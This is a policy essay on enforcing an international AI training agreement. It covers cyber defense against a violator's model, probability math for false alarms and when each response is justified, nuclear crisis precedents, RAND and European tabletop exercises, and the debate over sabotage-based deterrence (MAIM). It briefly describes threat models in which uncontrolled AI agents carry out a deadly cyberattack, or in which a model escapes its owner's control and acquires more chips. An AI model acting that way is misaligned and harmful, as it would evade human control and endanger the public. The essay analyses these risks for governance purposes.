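Governments can begin defensive work without the violator's consent and while they are still debating other responses. Computer networks are the most urgent case. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

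If a violator's model had this ability, it could start looking for targets on the day training ended, or earlier if the violator used a checkpoint. Operators of power grids, hospitals and data centers would have to fix the most serious flaws in their systems before then, so they should start when the violation is confirmed rather than wait to see whether the run finishes. They would also need to know what the model could do, but they could estimate this only roughly from its training FLOP.

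Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others misuse or build carelessly. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful. They think that defenders may eventually secure all critical networks, but that attackers will probably have capable models first. They also expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to remain far easier to use than to defend against. An agreement could make defense harder if it left defenders with older models than the violator's.

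### Does a finished model end the contest?

Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, so in their view all the measures in this section come too late. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government that let such a model run could not rely on halving the model's chips, because the remaining copies might find a way to get more.

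The case for containment starts from the ordinary work needed to turn a better model into power over other countries, such as running experiments, building factories and training soldiers. Most of this takes longer than a training run. Companies have held leads of two to six months over open models without gaining control of their rivals. But those companies were selling their models to the public, and none was trying to disable its competitors.

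What can be done after training ends depends largely on what the violator has trained. A model that barely exceeds the draft's limit would offer little beyond the models anyone can already download. A model that could do most AI research by itself would be much more dangerous, but it would still need thousands of chips for some weeks to produce a much better successor. Containing it during those weeks seems possible if the other parties know where the chips are and can shut most of them down within days.

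## Acting fast or acting surely: false alarms and escalation

Governments can respond sooner if they accept weaker evidence of a violation, but they would then sometimes act against a country that had kept the agreement.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites, of which 20 are violating the agreement. The test catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites, so it produces 67 alarms, 18 at guilty sites and 49 at innocent ones. A flagged site therefore has only a 27 percent chance of being guilty, because innocent sites are so much more common.

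If the tests are independent, each further positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. A second positive raises the chance of guilt to 87 percent and a third to 99 percent. The table shows how long it takes to reach this certainty, assuming that the first alarm comes on day 10 of a 29-day run and that each further test takes five days, about as long as a challenge inspection under the draft agreement.

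| Positive tests | Chance of guilt | Day of the run | Time left | Violators caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 10 | 19 days | 90% |
| 2 | 87% | 15 | 14 days | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 20 | 9 days | 73% |

A response that takes ten days, like the American raid on Libya in 1986, could stop the run after two positive tests but not after three. Requiring three positive results would also let 27 percent of violators escape a response, since each test misses some of them.

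Tests that share a source of error add much less evidence. An innocent data center serving millions of users gives off a lot of heat and draws a lot of power, so if it fails a test based on heat, it will probably fail one based on electricity too. Suppose that half of the innocent sites that fail the heat test also fail the power test, along with 95 percent of the guilty ones. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.9, and the chance of guilt rises to 41 percent instead of 87. Reports from three intelligence agencies have the same problem if all three rely on the same spy. Chip records or an interview with a technician would be a better second test, because whatever caused the first error is less likely to affect them.

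The results also depend on how common violations are. If only 0.2 percent of sites were guilty, the chance that a site was guilty would be 3.5 percent after one alarm, and three alarms would raise it only to 92 percent. If a fifth of the governments that refuse inspectors were cheating, one alarm at a site that had refused them would raise the chance of guilt to 82 percent.

### How much proof each response needs

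A government should act when the expected harm of waiting exceeds the expected harm of acting wrongly. Let p be the chance of guilt, H the harm that the forbidden model would do, and d the chance that waiting for another test makes the response too late. Let W be the harm of acting against an innocent site. The government should act if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × W,

which means that p must exceed W ÷ (W + dH).

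The table sets H at 100 and uses invented values for W. In the middle column, waiting five more days carries a 20 percent risk of being too late. In the last column, this is the government's final chance to act, so d is 1.

| Response | Harm if the site is innocent (W) | Proof needed if there is some time | Proof needed at the last chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day pause | 1 | 5% (one alarm) | 1% (one alarm) |
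| Closing cloud accounts | 10 | 33% (two alarms) | 9% (one alarm) |
| Damaging cyberattack | 100 | 83% (two alarms) | 50% (two alarms) |
| Missile strike | 1,000 | 98% (three alarms) | 91% (three alarms) |

Reversible responses need less proof because later evidence can correct a mistake. A paused site can resume work if the second test clears it, but a bombing and the deaths it causes can't be undone. Inspectors can also run the second and third tests during a verified pause without using up the time left. A government can therefore have enough proof for a pause on day 10 and still collect the evidence it would need for a harsher response.

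The rule leaves out the harm a response does even when the suspect is guilty. A strike on a nuclear-armed violator could start a war worse than anything the model would do, and in that case no number of positive tests would justify the strike.

Governments will also disagree about the values of H and W. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, for which inspections mattered most. An AI agreement could state in advance how much proof each response requires, but its members would have to negotiate those standards in the same way.

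### Errors in nuclear crises

Nuclear forces have had to check several false alarms in far less time. On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the sensors.

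The American officers had an independent test, and Petrov had a sound idea of how unlikely the attack was. Inspectors who suspect a forbidden training run would have days instead of minutes, which should make false alarms easier to catch. But *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) argues that long periods of doubt can also be dangerous when weapons can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Doubt about which warhead a missile carries ends when it lands, but before launch it can last for weeks, giving a government time to raise its alert level or attack first.

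The United States made both kinds of error over Cuba in 1962. Its intelligence analysts spotted Soviet coastal defense missiles but wrongly judged them to be conventional, so American invasion plans badly underestimated the danger. The Soviet Union had shipped about eighty of these missiles along with their nuclear warheads. US leaders also assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba carried nuclear weapons. During the 1973 war in the Middle East, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was moving nuclear warheads to Egypt. According to Acton, this mistake helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have led the Soviet Union to begin its own alert.

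Data centers are ambiguous in the same way, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Acton expects leaders to assume the worst when their analysts cannot tell. If they did so with data centers, a report meaning "27 percent" could reach a president as "probably guilty". None of these errors led to nuclear war, but that is only limited reassurance about an AI agreement. In those crises, firing first risked national destruction, whereas a government might believe that it could sabotage a data center and get away with it.

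### What officials did in simulated AI crises

RAND has tested how officials might reason under such doubt. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which 50 people played senior US national security officials. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The scenario began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

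The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks quickly. A wrong guess in the first week could have turned the United States against the country whose help it needed. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed players toward more aggressive responses. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

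Another RAND exercise is closer to a suspected breakout. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which US intelligence reported that China was starting a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within 12 months. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players saw the same evidence but disagreed about H in the decision rule, and better inspections would not have settled that disagreement.

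*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards. The players had no agreed thresholds for calling the situation a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

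In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race for advanced AI, players represent several rival powers. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments sometimes take military action against the leader when they think they are falling behind. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The announcement is weaker evidence than the players' own choices because it reflects what the game's designers already believed.

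The players in these exercises all knew that nobody would really die, and most sessions lasted only a few hours. None of the exercises simulated a violation of a signed AI agreement with an inspection procedure. They are still useful evidence that officials given the same intelligence can choose opposite responses, and that those who fear a permanent disadvantage are the most willing to skip checks.

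### Would threats of sabotage make crises more dangerous?

Supporters of MAIM want states to threaten sabotage before a rival's project succeeds, which usually means before the evidence is complete. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this could not be as stable as nuclear deterrence, because AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country could therefore advance in steps that each seem too small to fight over.

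Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that one clear line is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The critics' objection is also somewhat weaker under a signed agreement, because both sides have accepted a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, even if better training methods gradually make it less useful.

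But the example of the generals also supports Wildeford and Delaney, who point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review. If an American threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks on the power grid, it should also make China hesitate to sabotage an American data center. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliation, and that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can tell who did it. This answer is reasonable for secret tampering that looks like bad luck, but poor for an open attack, after which the victim would have only a few suspects and might retaliate against the wrong one.

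Poor information is the most serious problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, data centers and computing power are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials because its developers had relied more on better methods than on larger clusters. The United States might just as easily make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was about to build superintelligence. Each government might then attack first because it expected the other to do so.

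Hendrycks and Khoja say that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want to reduce these dangers through inspections, regular talks and a known sequence of increasingly severe responses. They are right about where the uncertainty comes from, but a government that considers sabotage a normal response is more likely to attack over a false alarm than one that considers it an act of war. The inspections would help, but rivals willing to accept them would already be close to an agreement.

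Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, fears that the two sides would watch each other so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the difference. A nuclear first strike pays only if its prize is worth more than

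(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. With I at 10 and D at 100, the prize must exceed 1,000 if π is 10 percent, but only 22 if π is 90 percent. The paper assumes that a country that loses the race to AGI will be completely dominated and unable to retaliate, so nothing holds the leader back.

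Mazarr rejects that assumption. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would be worth a war. If he is right, the loser keeps its nuclear weapons, and H is smaller than MAIM's supporters believe. He accepts that fear could still lead governments to attack if AI research suddenly accelerated. If automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, rivals would usually have time for a second and third test before doing anything destructive.

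It is also unclear how much the threat would deter. Researchers at RAND objected that a country loses its AI program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't prevent the attempt, because the rival would have to spend money on defenses and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These benefits are weaker than deterrence. To be deterred, a violator needs to fear losing something besides the project itself, as in Gan's model.

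In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. These are personal judgments, but multiplied together they give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working, even though Delaney takes it seriously. On the same figures, there is a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

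### Gaining speed with less risk

An agreed temporary halt offers the best combination of speed and safety, since one alarm is enough to justify it. The parties could require the accuser to idle the same number of its own chips until the inspection ended, to discourage it from using a halt against a rival's lawful project. This would be a small burden in a dispute over a small cluster but a heavy one in a dispute over 100,000 chips. A halt could also give false reassurance, because the suspect might stop the machines that inspectors are watching and continue elsewhere from a copied checkpoint.

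Escalating in steps lets governments match their response to the evidence. They might begin with a halt and a demand for access, then close cloud accounts, withhold chip licenses and finally consider sabotage. Delaney points out that early steps can also show a rival where the limits are, leaving time to negotiate before a war. But the violator can use the same time to finish the run. With four steps five days apart, a response that begins on day 15 of the 29-day run reaches its last step on day 30, after the run has ended.

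The other side may also misunderstand a step. Acton warns that if a government misses a nuclear signal, the sender may conclude that its rival has ignored the signal and escalate further. A mild cyberattack mistaken for an equipment failure could have the same result. Governments should therefore announce the early steps and explain what would end them.

Prepared responses would have helped players in several of the exercises. Those in RAND's Los Angeles scenario wanted a plan for identifying and shutting down compromised systems, and the European officials wanted agreed thresholds for a crisis. Delaney suggests contingency plans for stopping a rival's AI development, so that leaders who suddenly decide to act have better options. An ambitious official could abuse such a plan by presenting it as the only one ready. Preparations such as moving missiles into range can also look like the start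 of an attack. A two-year-old plan may list data centers that now do different work. Governments could fully prepare the milder responses but require a new decision, based on current evidence, for anything destructive.

Automatic triggers save the most decision time, but they also act on the test's errors. Suppose a system tests the 980 innocent sites in the earlier example once a month. If it acts on one alarm, it will wrongly penalize 49 of them each month. If it waits for three independent alarms, it will still wrongly penalize about three every two years. That error rate might be acceptable for a short pause, but not for a missile strike. Automatic triggers can also be manipulated. A violator could keep its activity just below the threshold, and a hostile country could feed in false data to trigger a response against someone else.

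Automatic systems can also react to one another. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs responding to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 9 percent within minutes. Prices recovered in less than an hour, but bombed data centers could not be restored that quickly. The same article describes a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which players ran a Chinese military command and could let an AI system fire on its own. Every group kept a human in charge of the decision to fire, even as the crisis got worse. This suggests that governments would be reluctant to automate force, though they might accept an automatic halt or an expiring chip license.

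A hotline adds little risk and can prevent the worst misunderstandings. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from American depth charges could not reach Moscow and nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their leaders the next year. A suspect could use such a link to stall or lie, so an accuser should keep collecting evidence while the two sides talk. The link also fails if nobody answers, as when China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The new US-China incident channel would therefore need to require a reply within hours.

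Governments can also reduce the fear that makes them rush. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to disrupt. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI lead against its rivals. It concludes that this would be difficult if the rivals were very sure that the United States had both the lead and hostile intent, but more promising if they had doubts. A violator could make the same promise in bad faith to discourage a response. Even an honest promise would not reduce the danger that the violator loses control of its model, so it would justify waiting longer only for governments that mainly fear domination.
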